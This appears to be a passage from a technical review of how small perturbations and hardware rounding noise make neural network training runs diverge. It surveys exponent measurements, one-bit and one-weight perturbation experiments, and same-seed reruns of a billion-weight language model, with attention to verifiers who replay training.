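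Each $\Lambda$ describes one starting point, so researchers repeat the measurement from many starting points and average the results. They discard a starting point if a straight line fits the logarithm of the separation poorly ($R^2$ of 0.9 or less) or if the slope is below 0.05. A run can therefore count as showing no exponential growth and still be unstable over a long segment. For instance, a slope of 0.04 per step is below the cutoff, but at that rate a separation grows a millionfold in about 345 steps.

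### An 83-weight network

Danovski and colleagues trained a network with 83 weights to classify iris flowers into three species using four measurements of each flower. They used all 120 training flowers at every step and kept the learning rate constant, so nothing was random once training had begun.

At a learning rate of 1, the separation usually grew exponentially early in training. The researchers tried 500 starting points with five perturbed copies each, and about 90% passed the filter. The average exponent was 0.33, or 39% growth per step. It settled at this value as the initial perturbation shrank, as it should if the growth is exponential. The loss still fell close to zero, though not smoothly.

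At a learning rate of 0.01, the loss fell at every step and the separation between the copies did not grow exponentially. It rose and fell irregularly and then increased slowly, even when the perturbation was only $10^{-14}$, while the loss curves of all the copies coincided. Danovski and colleagues think the copies slowly drift apart because increasing the weights keeps lowering the loss after the network has learned to classify the flowers, so the weights keep growing in every copy. They consider this more likely than random movement along directions in which the loss is flat. Random movement would make some weights travel a long way but end up near where they started, and they found no such weights.

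In networks perturbed after 4,000 training steps, the separation mostly stayed flat or shrank slowly, with occasional bumps. This is closer to a verifier's situation, because replay usually starts from a checkpoint rather than the initial weights.

At a learning rate of 5, the network learned almost nothing. Its loss switched between irregular bursts and a regular cycle through three regions. The researchers could detect exponential separation within the bursts only some of the time.

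### How the learning rate changes the growth

Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, applied the method to a larger network, with one hidden layer of 64 units and 50,890 weights. They trained it to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small images, using all 60,000 training images at every step. They measured time in epochs, or passes through the training data, so each epoch was one step.

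At a learning rate of 10, the separation grew exponentially for about 30 steps and then levelled off. Averaged over 50 starting points, the exponent was about 0.68, which nearly doubles the separation at every step. This rate is consistent with growth ending after about 30 steps, since the perturbation changes each weight by $5 \times 10^{-9}$ on average and would grow to 1, roughly the size of the starting weights, after 28 steps.

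At low learning rates, none of the starting points passed the filter for exponential growth. The share that passed rose steeply between learning rates of 1 and 10 and reached about 100% near 7.5. Near 7.5, the network also needed the fewest steps to classify 90% of the test images correctly.

Jiménez-González and colleagues found the same pattern on the iris data, with other activation functions, with a penalty on large weights, and in a small convolutional network (a type designed for images). They also found it in a network of 789,258 weights trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, although the target there was only 30% accuracy. The details varied. For example, with the sigmoid activation function, learning was close to its fastest over a broad range of learning rates and slowed again only above a learning rate of about 30.

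Jiménez-González and colleagues argue that the sensitivity itself speeds up learning by making the network explore more of the loss surface. The coincidence of fast learning and sensitivity is weak evidence for this, because the learning rate could cause each separately. A higher learning rate makes each step longer, which speeds up learning until the steps overshoot too much, and overshooting also drives nearby runs apart. Whatever the cause, engineers who tune the learning rate for speed may well choose a value at which small differences grow, which matters to anyone repeating a run.

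Training runs that start almost identically can separate exponentially even while the loss falls steadily. Danovski and colleagues saw this in preliminary runs on 5,000 MNIST images at a learning rate of 1.

A follow-up paper, *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2026), compressed the MNIST network's roughly 50,000 weights into a single number per step, chosen to preserve the distances between the weights at different steps as well as possible. At a learning rate of 10, the gap between runs in this number also grew exponentially for about 30 steps. In one pair of runs, the growth began to level off at step 24.

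The researchers compared these times with the step at which the two copies' test accuracies stopped moving together, which was step 20 in one example. The two times had a correlation of 0.69 across starting points. They also trained one reference network and 25 perturbed copies at each of several learning rates. The final values of the compressed number stayed in a narrow range at learning rates below about 7.5 and spread out widely at higher rates. Compression to one number can hide differences, so two runs with similar final values may still have quite different weights.

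### Small batches and negative curvature

The MNIST network's sharpness settled near $2/\eta$ at learning rates of 7.5 and 10, which puts it at the edge of stability. Growth can also come from negative curvature. In *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD*, Herrmann, Granz and Landgraf (2022) trained networks on small batches of images of handwritten digits and clothing. The networks were small enough that they could compute the whole Hessian at every step. For most of training, almost no direction had a curvature above $2/\eta$, so nearly all the stretching came from negative curvature.

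Herrmann and colleagues then changed SGD to remove the part of each update along stretching directions. The networks got stuck at much lower accuracy. Removing the part along all directions of positive curvature did much less harm. When they started removing the stretching directions only after 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 steps, learning slowed from that point.

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that SGD cannot avoid this local instability without learning worse. But the experiment doesn't show that instability is useful in itself. They suggest that negative curvature marks directions in which the loss can still fall a long way, so blocking those directions would also block progress.

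Their longer measurements show why an exponent from the start of training can mislead. Two slightly different networks separated exponentially at first, but as their accuracy levelled off, the growth slowed to a combination of a steady drift and a random walk. The distance kept increasing, but more and more slowly relative to its size. For example, a distance that grows in proportion to the number of steps needs another 1,000 steps to double after step 1,000 and another 10,000 after step 10,000, so its exponent tends to zero even though the distance keeps growing.

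### A transformer past the edge of stability

Training can be past the edge of stability without being chaotic. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, illustrates this with a one-weight loss that Jiménez-González and colleagues also use, apart from a constant:

$$V(w) = \tfrac14 (w^2 - 1)^2$$

The curvature at the two minima, $w = 1$ and $w = -1$, is 2, so gradient descent can settle there only if the learning rate is below 1. From 1 to about 1.24, it ends up alternating between two values. As the learning rate increases further, the cycle lengthens to four values and then eight, and above about 1.31 Farid found no cycle of up to 64 steps. While a stable cycle exists, nearby runs generally converge to each other. The exponent turns positive only at higher learning rates, where training becomes chaotic.

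Farid also trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next symbol in sequences from a 12-symbol alphabet. Each update used the whole dataset. In 26 runs with learning rates from 0.05 to 1.6, he trained for at least 3,000 steps and then measured growth over 400 more. He multiplied the matrices $I - \eta H_t$ along the run and tracked how much they stretched small vectors, rather than training perturbed copies. He rescaled the vectors as he went so that the growth could not saturate. The fastest-growing separation changed by a factor of 0.9998 to 1.019 every two steps, which gives an exponent between about −0.0001 and 0.0094 per step.

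The separation between these runs grew by less than 1% per step, much more slowly than the sharpness alone would suggest. The sharpness was 5% to 14% above $2/\eta$, so the separation along the sharpest direction would have grown by 10% to 28% per step if that direction had stayed fixed. Growth was probably slower because the sharpest direction turned by a median of 86 degrees from one step to the next. A separation stretched at one step then points mostly away from the sharpest direction at the next.

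Farid is this preprint's sole author and used an AI assistant to write and run the experiments, so the numbers need independent confirmation.

### The rates in a common unit

Because all three studies with numerical exponents used the whole dataset for each update, their rates can be compared per step.

| Study | Network | Learning rate | When measured | Exponent per step | Steps for millionfold growth |
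|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danovski and colleagues | 83 weights, iris data | 1 | Early in training | 0.33 | 42 |
| Jiménez-González and colleagues | 50,890 weights, MNIST | 10 | First 30 steps or so | 0.68 | 20 |
| Farid | One-block transformer | 0.05 to 1.6 | After at least 3,000 steps | −0.0001 to 0.0094 | About 1,470 at the fastest rate |

In ordinary training with batches of 100 images, one pass through MNIST takes 600 steps, so an exponent of 0.68 per epoch would be only about 0.001 per step.

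The studies also measure separation differently. Danovski, Jiménez-González and their colleagues add up absolute differences, while Farid uses Euclidean distance. The choice doesn't affect the exponent in the long run, but it can affect a short measurement. For 50,890 weights, the sum of absolute differences is between 1 and 226 times the Euclidean distance. If that ratio changed from one extreme to the other within 30 steps, the exponent would shift by 0.18 per step, which is too little to explain the gap between 0.68 and 0.0094.

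The learning rates aren't comparable between networks, because growth depends on the learning rate multiplied by the curvature. A rate of 10 would be far too high for most training runs. It works for the MNIST network partly because the loss is flat there, with a sharpness that settles near 0.2. The starting weights may contribute to this flatness. Jiménez-González and colleagues drew them with a standard deviation of 1, whereas the standard deviation for a layer with 784 inputs is usually closer to 0.04. Such large weights push many hidden units to the flat ends of their activation function, where gradients are small.

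### From small networks to long training runs

None of these measurements was made under conditions close to those of large language model training. The largest network has fewer than a million weights, and the numerical exponents come from runs without small batches, momentum, Adam or a changing learning rate. Jiménez-González and colleagues list small batches and learning-rate schedules among the open questions. Small batches could raise or lower the exponent.

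The studies also do not establish the long-run exponent. The growth at 0.68 per step lasts about 30 steps, and Jiménez-González and colleagues describe it as a chaotic transient, a phase that training later leaves. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025), by contrast, cites numerical evidence that the regions of weight space where training ends up are themselves chaotic. If so, nearby runs would keep separating exponentially until they were as far apart as the region allows.

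An exponent measured in the first 30 steps of training could greatly overestimate the growth for a verifier who replays from a later checkpoint. Both Farid's late measurements and the iris networks perturbed after 4,000 steps showed little or no growth. But a small exponent can still produce a large separation over a long segment. At Farid's highest rate, a separation grows about 2.6-fold in 100 steps and about 12,000-fold in 1,000.

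## Experiments that change one bit or one weight

Exponents describe how fast two runs separate, but not how different the finished networks are. To measure that difference, researchers have made one tiny change to a network, trained the changed and unchanged copies to completion, and compared them. These experiments used small batches, momentum and changing learning rates, so they are closer to everyday training than the growth-rate measurements are.

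### One bit in a 14-layer network

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) investigated which source of randomness makes repeated runs differ most. They trained ResNet-14, a 14-layer image classifier, on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs, which come from ten classes. Each run lasted 500 epochs of about 98 steps, and the finished network classified about 90% of the 10,000 test photographs correctly. The learning rate rose to its peak over the first three epochs, a phase called *warm-up*, and then declined until the end.

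The starting weights, the data order and the random changes to the images (*data augmentation*) each had its own seed, so the researchers could vary one and fix the rest. The rounding noise from NVIDIA's cuDNN library has no seed, so they could only switch it on or off. They trained 100 networks for each source of randomness and computed the average churn between pairs.

New starting weights produced churn of 10.7%, a new data order 10.6%, new augmentation 10.7%, and cuDNN's noise alone 10.5%. Varying everything at once also produced 10.7%, but it should have produced more churn than any single source if each made its own contribution.

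Summers and Dinneen then looked for the smallest change with the same effect. They moved one weight in the first layer to the next number that a 32-bit float can hold, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. They kept everything else the same and ran cuDNN in its deterministic mode. The accuracies of the changed and unchanged networks differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch (25.74% against 25.56%), by 2.33 points after two, and by 10.42 points after three (41.27% against 30.85%).

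After 500 epochs the gap was only about 0.1 points, but the two networks' individual answers still differed. Across 100 networks, each with a different one-bit change, the average churn was 10.6%, or about 1,060 test photographs per pair. Averaging the outputs of two networks raised accuracy by 1.82 points, whether the pair differed in one bit or in every seed, while averaging two identical networks would not raise it at all.

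The difference probably soon spread beyond the one weight. The changed weight slightly alters the numbers that later layers add up, and some of those sums then round differently. Within a few steps, the two runs are likely to differ by rounding noise throughout the network, much as if the GPU had added the numbers in a different order.

These accuracies also allow a crude estimate of the growth rate. A separation that grows from $5 \times 10^{-10}$ to 1 in three epochs, or about 293 steps, has an average exponent of 0.073 per step. The true value could be quite different, because accuracy doesn't measure the distance between the weights and rounding errors add to the separation early on. Still, 0.073 lies between the rate for the iris network early in training (0.33) and the highest rate that Farid measured late in training (0.0094).

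Summers and Dinneen express the sensitivity as the ratio of the change in the final loss to the change in the weight, which was about 18 million. This ratio is of little use for predicting the effects of other perturbations because the final difference has saturated. A change ten times as large would probably lead to a similar final difference, and the ratio would fall to 1.8 million.

### Where one bit has less effect

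The same test on other networks gave similar results, with a few exceptions. The table compares the churn from changing one bit with the churn from varying every source of randomness. VGG-11 is an older image network, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs than CIFAR-10.

| Network | Data | Churn from one bit | Churn from all sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 5.5% |
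| One hidden layer, convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| One hidden layer, fully connected | CIFAR-10 | 23.4% | 24.9% |
| ResNet-6 | CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 20.1% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 6.5% | 6.6% |
| Small convolutional network | MNIST | 0.30% | 0.56% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 20.6% | 20.7% |
| Three-layer language model | Penn Treebank | 17.7% | 17.4% |

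The language model was a small recurrent network, which reads text in order and predicts each next word. Summers and Dinneen trained it on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and counted how often two models predicted different words. Changing one bit led to slightly more disagreement than changing the seed. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, varied by nearly the same amount in both cases.

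In linear models, which have no hidden layers, a one-bit change altered none of the test predictions and the runs stayed extremely close throughout training, as the theory for convex losses predicts.

Varying only the starting weights of the linear model gave 0.5% churn, while varying everything gave 5.5%. This is probably because an initial difference mostly fades, but differences in the data keep pushing the runs apart.

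When a single fully connected hidden layer was added, changing one bit had almost as much effect as using new seeds. With a convolutional hidden layer, or on MNIST, changing one bit produced only about half as much churn as using new seeds. Summers and Dinneen suspect that sensitivity depends on how the network's design, capacity and overfitting interact, but they didn't test this separately.

### One weight multiplied by 1.001

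Jordan (2023), in *Calibrated Chaos*, reached the same conclusion with a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10. He multiplied one randomly chosen weight by 1.001, which he calls "poking" the network, and left all the seeds unchanged. After 128 epochs, the poked and unpoked networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images on average, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds.

After shorter training, networks rerun with one small change disagreed with the original on 7.0% to 7.5% of images, compared with about 8.5% for networks with different seeds. This gap was larger than the one after longer training.

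Jordan saw a similar pattern in the spread of test accuracy between runs. With one epoch of training, varying only the starting weights, only the data order or only the augmentation produced 25% to 40% less spread than varying all three. By about 32 epochs, varying any one of them produced about as much spread as varying all three. At 64 epochs, the standard deviation was 0.158 points when only the starting weights varied and 0.160 points when all three did, a difference that was not statistically significant even with thousands of runs.

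The length of training may also help explain why earlier researchers ranked the sources differently. Jordan notes that some found the starting weights more important than the data order, while others found the reverse. At least one study that found the starting weights more important used a learning rate below the best value. Networks that share a starting point could still be influenced by it after a short run or one with a low learning rate.

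Other small changes at the start had a similar effect to the poke, including using a different first batch or computing only the first step in 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. So a verifier who repeats a whole run could end up with a different network if they use the wrong number format for a single step.

Jordan also poked networks partway through training. The later the poke, the less the final predictions differed from those of the unpoked network. (He argues that the variation between runs is mostly harmless, but that is a separate question from how sensitive training is.)

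### Perturbing a network at a chosen moment

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* introduced a way to study when randomness matters. Researchers train one network up to a chosen step, copy it, and finish training the two copies with different data orders and augmentations. If there is no loss barrier between the finished copies, the network was already *stable* when they copied it. Standard image networks became stable early in training.

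The two copies receive different noise at every step after the split, which makes it hard to separate the network's own sensitivity from the amount of noise. To remove the noise, Kwok and colleagues copied a partly trained network, perturbed one copy once, and finished training both with the same seeds and deterministic arithmetic. Without a perturbation, the two copies ended up identical.

They scaled each perturbation relative to the length of the network's initial weight vector, so a size of 0.01 means about 1% of that length. They tried two kinds of direction. A *batch perturbation* follows the gradient on one extra batch, so it resembles an extra training step. A *Gaussian perturbation* adds independent random noise to the weights.

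Most of the experiments used ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, on CIFAR-10. Training took 25,000 steps, or about 64 epochs, and the learning rate rose for the first 500 steps. At the start of training, a batch perturbation of 0.01% produced a large barrier. The researchers then perturbed a smaller and smaller share of the weights. A barrier still appeared when they changed a single weight by about a ten-thousandth of its typical size.

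Applying the same perturbations after 125 steps, 0.5% of the way into training, gave much lower barriers. Halfway through training, only the largest perturbations, at 10% of the initial length, still produced a barrier. The learning rate was still rising at step 125, so the early improvement must have come from a change in the network itself rather than from a falling learning rate.

At the start of training, both kinds of perturbation led to high barriers. Later, the direction of the perturbation mattered more, and the networks tolerated random noise better than an extra training step of the same size. Rounding noise on the same type of GPU is probably more like the random noise than the extra step.

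Kwok and colleagues also matched the units of the two copies, but this did not lower the barriers. A better matching method might, but they think this is unlikely because the same method lowers barriers between networks trained from different seeds. The activations in the last hidden layers also differed more when the perturbation was earlier or larger, which is further evidence that the copies were computing different things.

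### Why the distance did not appear to grow exponentially

Kwok and colleagues plotted the distance and the barrier over training, and neither grew exponentially. They averaged the curves for different perturbation sizes because the curves were so similar.

These results don't rule out a brief period of exponential growth. The perturbations covered a thousandfold range, from 0.01% to 10% of the initial length, so the similar curves suggest that the separations had already saturated by the time they became visible in the plots.

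Such growth would be easy to miss. At ResNet-14's rough rate of 0.073 per step, a separation grows a thousandfold in about 95 steps, less than 0.4% of a 25,000-step run. ResNet-20 may well have had a lower rate, especially during its warm-up, but even at a fifth of that rate, the thousandfold growth would fit in the first 2% of the plot. The slower increase afterwards would resemble the drift and random walk that Herrmann and colleagues saw in their small networks.

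This is only one possible explanation. Kwok and colleagues say more work is needed to find out what drives the growth they measured. A convincing test would record the distance at every step for the first few hundred steps after a very small perturbation.

### What raises or lowers sensitivity

Several training choices affected the size of the barrier a perturbation produced. Kwok and colleagues compared variants of their ResNet-20 set-up, while Summers and Dinneen tried to reduce the variation between finished ResNet-14 networks. Their results do not always agree.

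| Change to training | Barriers after a perturbation (Kwok and colleagues) | Variation between finished networks (Summers and Dinneen) |
|---|---|---|
| Wider network | Lower, in a network that was also shallower | Churn falls, with one bit or with new seeds |
| Longer warm-up | Lower | No result |
| Adam instead of SGD | Higher | No effect |
| Larger batches | Conflicting statements | No result |
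| Weight decay | Conflicting statements | No result |
| Lower learning rate | No separate test | Slightly more churn |
| Different momentum | No result | No reduction |
| Gradient clipping | No result | No effect |

**Width** had the clearest effect. When Summers and Dinneen made every layer of ResNet-14 one-eighth as wide, a one-bit change led to 38.0% churn. With layers eight times as wide as the original, it led to only 3.8%, though this was still as much as a new seed produced. The wider networks were more accurate, so their predictions had less room to differ.

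Kwok and colleagues' most stable single variant was an eight-layer network with wider layers and a similar total number of weights. They suggest that wide networks behave more like linear models during training, which would bring them closer to the convex case. Combining this design with a warm-up ten times as long lowered the barriers further, but perturbations at the start of training still produced some barriers.

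Kwok and colleagues found that Adam made ResNet-20 less stable, while Summers and Dinneen found that it made no difference. The results are compatible, because changing one bit when training with SGD already produced nearly as much variation as changing every seed. A less stable optimizer could hardly add to that variation, so its effect would not show up in a comparison of finished networks.

The effects of batch size and weight decay on stability remain unclear. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at each step to keep them from growing too large. Kwok and colleagues report in their main text that larger batches improved stability and weight decay reduced it, but their appendix reports the opposite for both. An earlier study by Altıntaş and colleagues, which the main text cites, supports the claim that larger batches help.

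The same study found that lower learning rates make networks more stable to training noise. But when Summers and Dinneen lowered the peak rate from 0.40 to 0.10 and varied only the data order, churn rose from 10.6% to 11.6%. A long run may give the networks enough time to diverge even if each step separates them less. Lengthening training from 50 to 2,000 epochs barely changed the spread in accuracy.

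### Sensitivity in fine-tuning

Image networks were often more stable when fine-tuned than when trained from random weights, as one might expect, since fine-tuning starts from a network that has already learned something. Kwok and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning started from the fully trained network, perturbations of up to 1% of the initial length produced no measurable barrier. The network behaved more like one trained from scratch when fine-tuning started from a checkpoint only 0.24% of the way through the CIFAR-100 training.

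Longer pretraining did not always lower the barriers. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model, from checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. The longest-trained checkpoint had the largest barriers on two of the five tasks, both of which involve judging whether one text follows from or answers another.

Kwok and colleagues suspect that the longest-trained BERT had adapted too closely to its pretraining data and become brittle. They note that, before fine-tuning, it scored worse on these two tasks than the earlier checkpoints. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because each task has only two possible answers and all the scores were between 44% and 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

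Tests on other models showed a similar pattern. Fine-tuning OLMo, a language model with about a billion weights, on school mathematics problems produced higher barriers when it started from later pretraining checkpoints. The checkpoints were taken after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens (word fragments).

They also fine-tuned four vision transformers (ViTs), which apply the architecture of language models to images. One that had received an extra round of training on ImageNet had barriers ten times as high as those of a model of the same size without it. This comparison is less direct than the one for OLMo, because the two ViTs are separate published models rather than checkpoints from one run.

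These results mean that a verifier cannot assume a run is stable because it is far into training, especially if the data or the learning rate then changes. In the ResNets, larger weight distances went with higher barriers, but in fine-tuned BERT models the two had little or no correlation.

### How long the sensitive phase lasts

Summers and Dinneen appear to disagree with Kwok and colleagues about whether training is especially sensitive at the beginning. Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for some number of epochs and only then let the data order, the augmentation or cuDNN's rounding vary. When the noise began after 50 of the 500 epochs, accuracy varied nearly as much between runs as when the noise began immediately. Starting it later reduced the spread only gradually, and they concluded that the beginning is not particularly sensitive. In Kwok and colleagues' experiments,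 delaying the perturbation by only 125 steps, or about a third of an epoch, sharply reduced the barriers.

Much of the conflict comes from what they measured. Two networks can lie in the same bowl of the loss surface, with no barrier between them, and still have quite different weights and predictions. In Kwok and colleagues' fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks, delaying a perturbation of $10^{-5}$ until a tenth of the way through fine-tuning only reduced the final distance between the weights from 39.4 to 38.0. The barrier was zero in both cases, so the networks were stable by that measure even though their weights had moved apart.

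The spread in accuracy has a different weakness, which is that it can stay high while churn falls considerably. If each unstable test image is classified correctly or incorrectly independently of the others, the variance of the accuracy is proportional to the number of unstable images, and the standard deviation is proportional to the square root of that number. Halving the number of unstable images then halves churn but lowers the standard deviation by only 29%. The MNIST results fit this pattern. Churn from a one-bit change was 46% lower than churn from all sources, while the standard deviation of accuracy was only 24% lower. A spread that is "nearly as high" after 50 epochs could therefore accompany a real drop in churn.

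The experiments also used different kinds of noise. Kwok and colleagues perturbed a network once and then trained both copies identically. In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, the noise began while the learning rate was still close to its peak and continued for the remaining 450 epochs. Continuing noise can keep runs apart even if each disturbance fades, as in the linear models. Kwok and colleagues confirmed that one perturbation the size of a single step's data noise produces lower barriers than different noise at every later step.

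The choice of measure must matter too, because continuing noise can't be the whole explanation. The networks in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* also received different noise at every step after the split, yet they ended up with no barrier between them if the split came after the early phase.

Jordan's experiment falls between the others because it used a single perturbation but measured predictions. Later perturbations led to less churn, so the timing of a single perturbation does affect predictions. One reading that fits all of these results is that the first steps largely determine which bowl a run ends up in, while later noise moves runs apart within it. Testing this properly would require applying both single and continuing noise to the same network at many different times, and recording the distance, barrier and churn for each.

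A verifier who compares weights has to allow for the distance between networks in the same bowl, so low barriers after the early phase don't help much. But all of these experiments compared networks at the end of training, often tens of thousands of steps after the change. Replaying a short segment gives a late perturbation much less time to grow, so the distance at the end of the segment could be far smaller.

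## Reruns that share every seed and differ only in hardware noise

In an ordinary rerun, nobody deliberately changes a weight, and only the hardware and software can make the results differ. Several groups have measured how far such runs diverge, first in image classifiers and more recently in a language model with a billion weights.

### The same training on a CPU and on a GPU

In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained a 32-layer image network on CIFAR-10, using either ordinary processors (CPUs) or GPUs. They trained five networks for each combination of shared settings. They prepared and stored all the altered images in advance so that the data order and augmentation would repeat exactly. The table gives the average churn between the five networks.

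| What the runs shared | Churn on CPU | Churn on GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Data order and augmentation | 7.87% | 7.73% |
| Starting weights | 5.74% | 5.85% |
| Both | 0.00% | 3.7% |

CPU runs that shared everything still had identical weights after 10,000 steps. The weights of the corresponding GPU runs differed within 100 steps, and the finished networks disagreed on 3.7% of the test images.

GPU noise therefore caused about half as much churn as new starting weights did. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, cuDNN's noise alone caused nearly as much churn as new seeds. The length of training may explain the difference. In the table, sharing the starting weights lowers churn even if the data order differs, so the starting weights still had some influence at the end of training. Jordan also saw this influence in short runs, but it had disappeared after the 500 epochs that Summers and Dinneen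 used.

In some set-ups, fixing the seeds is enough to make reruns identical. According to *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), Jordan's image networks came out the same every time once he fixed the seeds for the starting weights, data order and augmentation.

### How much of the spread in scores comes from the GPU

Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 a hundred times on an NVIDIA GPU, fifty times with the same seeds and fifty with different seeds. The standard deviation of test accuracy across the same-seed runs was 74% of that across the different-seed runs. For test loss, it was 87%.

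These figures are ratios of standard deviations, so they don't measure the GPU's share of the randomness. The variances of independent causes add, so a share would have to come from the squared ratios, which are 55% and 76%. Even those aren't really shares, because the effects of noise saturate. If either the seeds or the GPU alone can produce nearly all of the variation, there is no sensible way to divide it between them.

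The ratios are also imprecise. If the scores follow a bell curve, fifty runs per group give a 95% interval of roughly 56% to 98% for accuracy and 66% to 116% for loss. The loss results are therefore compatible with different seeds adding no variation beyond the GPU's noise.

The underlying numbers are also odd. The same-seed runs have a standard deviation of two percentage points in accuracy but only 0.003 in loss, whereas other studies of similar networks on CIFAR-10 found a spread in accuracy of a few tenths of a point or less. Morin and Willetts may have swapped the two columns, which would swap the 74% and the 87% but leave the range unchanged.

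### Which hardware and settings matter

In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues compared noise from seeds with noise from tooling, meaning the hardware and software together, by switching each off separately. For a 50-layer network on ImageNet, tooling noise alone led to 14.68% churn and seed noise alone to 14.89%. For most of the other networks, tooling noise affected both churn and weight distance somewhat less than seed noise did.

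The spread in accuracy varied too much to show whether seed noise or hardware noise had the larger effect. With seed noise alone, the accuracy of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.05 points on one type of GPU and 0.13 on another, each estimated from only ten runs.

The network's design greatly affected how much accuracy varied across reruns. Zhuang and colleagues trained a small three-layer network with and without *batch normalization*, which rescales the numbers inside a network using their average and spread over the batch. Adding it lowered the standard deviation of accuracy from 0.86 to 0.30 percentage points.

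Zhuang and colleagues also compared three types of NVIDIA GPU. Under tooling noise, runs on the V100 diverged the most, both in weights and in predictions. The V100 also has the most cores of the three (5,120, against 3,584 and 3,072), so the order of additions may vary more because more work runs in parallel, but three GPUs are too few to establish this. Using Tensor Cores, the GPU's units for multiplying matrices, did not reduce the noise. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this to the operations that Tensor Cores do not support, which still run on the ordinary cores.

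Google's TPU, a chip that executes its operations in a fixed order, gave the same accuracy in every run with fixed seeds. But if the inputs arrive in a different order, the TPU adds them in a different order. Zhuang and colleagues showed this by training ten small networks on TPUs with all 50,000 training images in a single batch, changing only the order of the images within the batch between runs. The exact sum of the gradients doesn't depend on that order, yet the trained networks gave different predictions.

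On the GPUs, two TensorFlow settings removed the tooling noise. One makes the program use only deterministic operations, and the other does the same for cuDNN's kernels. On a V100, deterministic training took 1% more GPU time for one common image network and 85% more for another. In the worst case, a network with large filters took more than seven times as long to train on an older GPU.

Each of these runs used a single chip. Language models usually train on many, so the reductions between GPUs are another possible cause of differences between reruns.

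### Repeating the training of a language model

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated the whole pretraining of a billion-weight language model to find out how much a model's behaviour depends on the particular run that produced it.

The original model belongs to DataDecide, a collection of models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained on 25 different datasets. Ai2 trained the billion-weight model three times on each dataset, using a different seed each time. The seed sets the starting weights and the data order, and nothing else in training is deliberately random. Chang and colleagues repeated one of these runs twice with its original seed. They did not switch on any deterministic settings. Each run processed 100 billion tokens in 69,369 steps, or about 1.4 million tokens per step. A rerun took about four days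 on one machine with eight H200 GPUs.

Ai2 had released the models without a file of training settings, so Chang and colleagues rebuilt the settings from Ai2's scripts before repeating the run. They could not match the type of GPU or the exact versions of the software libraries, but they confirmed that all 99 of the starting weight tensors (the arrays that hold the weights) matched the original in every value.

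A language model does slightly better on text it has just read, so its loss on recent batches shows which batches it saw. Chang and colleagues used this to check the data order for Ai2's smaller models, which have 150 million weights. Each model's loss on the 50 batches before step 1,250 was about 0.30 lower when those batches came from the order the researchers had rebuilt for its seed than when they came from any other order. Anyone who repeats someone else's run needs a check like this, because after a few thousand steps the separation caused by a wrong data order would be hard to tell from the separation that rounding noise causes anyway.

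### The first hundred steps

Chang and colleagues trained three copies of the billion-weight model for 100 steps to find out when same-seed runs start to differ. Two copies ran on one machine and the third on another with the same type of GPU. After one step, at least 93 of the 99 weight tensors differed. The relative L2 distance between the copies was $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$, about 40 times the unit roundoff of a 32-bit float. Rounding the weights to store them in 32 bits could not alone produce a difference that large, so most of it must have come from computing the update.

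The training logs did not show this at first because they record the loss to only four digits. The logged losses of two copies first differed between step 7 and step 26, depending on the pair. The gradient norm, logged to the same precision, first differed between steps 4 and 6. Two runs can therefore have matching loss curves over the first few steps without being bitwise identical.

At step 100, the distance between copies was $1.9 \times 10^{-2}$ on the same machine and $2.0 \times 10^{-2}$ on different machines. Chang and colleagues had predicted a distance between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-1}$, a thousandfold range that shows how little anyone knew about the size of this noise.

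The distance grew about 7,600-fold between step 1 and step 100. If the growth was exponential throughout, the exponent was

$$\frac{\ln(1.9\times10^{-2} / 2.5\times10^{-6})}{99} \approx 0.09 \text{ per step}$$

This rate is close to the crude estimate of 0.073 for ResNet-14 and about ten times the highest rate Farid measured late in his small transformer's training.

New noise at every step also adds to the distance, and could conceivably explain it without any amplification. A hundred errors as large as the first, all pointing in the same direction, would add up to only $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$. But language model training usually begins with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises, and larger steps produce larger errors. If the learning rate rose in proportion to the step number, the hundredth error would be a hundred times the first, and perfectly aligned errors would add up to $1.3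 \times 10^{-2}$, which is not far below the measured distance. Independent errors would add up to only about $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$, and the noise here is probably closer to independent than to aligned. So the runs very probably did amplify their differences, but 0.09 per step may overstate the rate.

### The rest of the run

Chang and colleagues then compared the first full rerun with the original model every 2,500 steps. They express the distance between the two models as a share of the distance between Ai2's runs with different seeds, which was 1.42 at the end of training. The table's distances for steps 2,500 and 35,000 are these shares multiplied by 1.42, on the assumption that runs with different seeds were that far apart at those steps too.

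| Step | Part of training completed | Relative L2 distance between same-seed runs | Share of the distance between different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | under 0.001% |
| 100 | 0.14% | 0.019 to 0.020 | about 1% |
| 2,500 | 3.6% | about 1.22 | 86% |
| 35,000 | 50% | about 1.33 | 94% |
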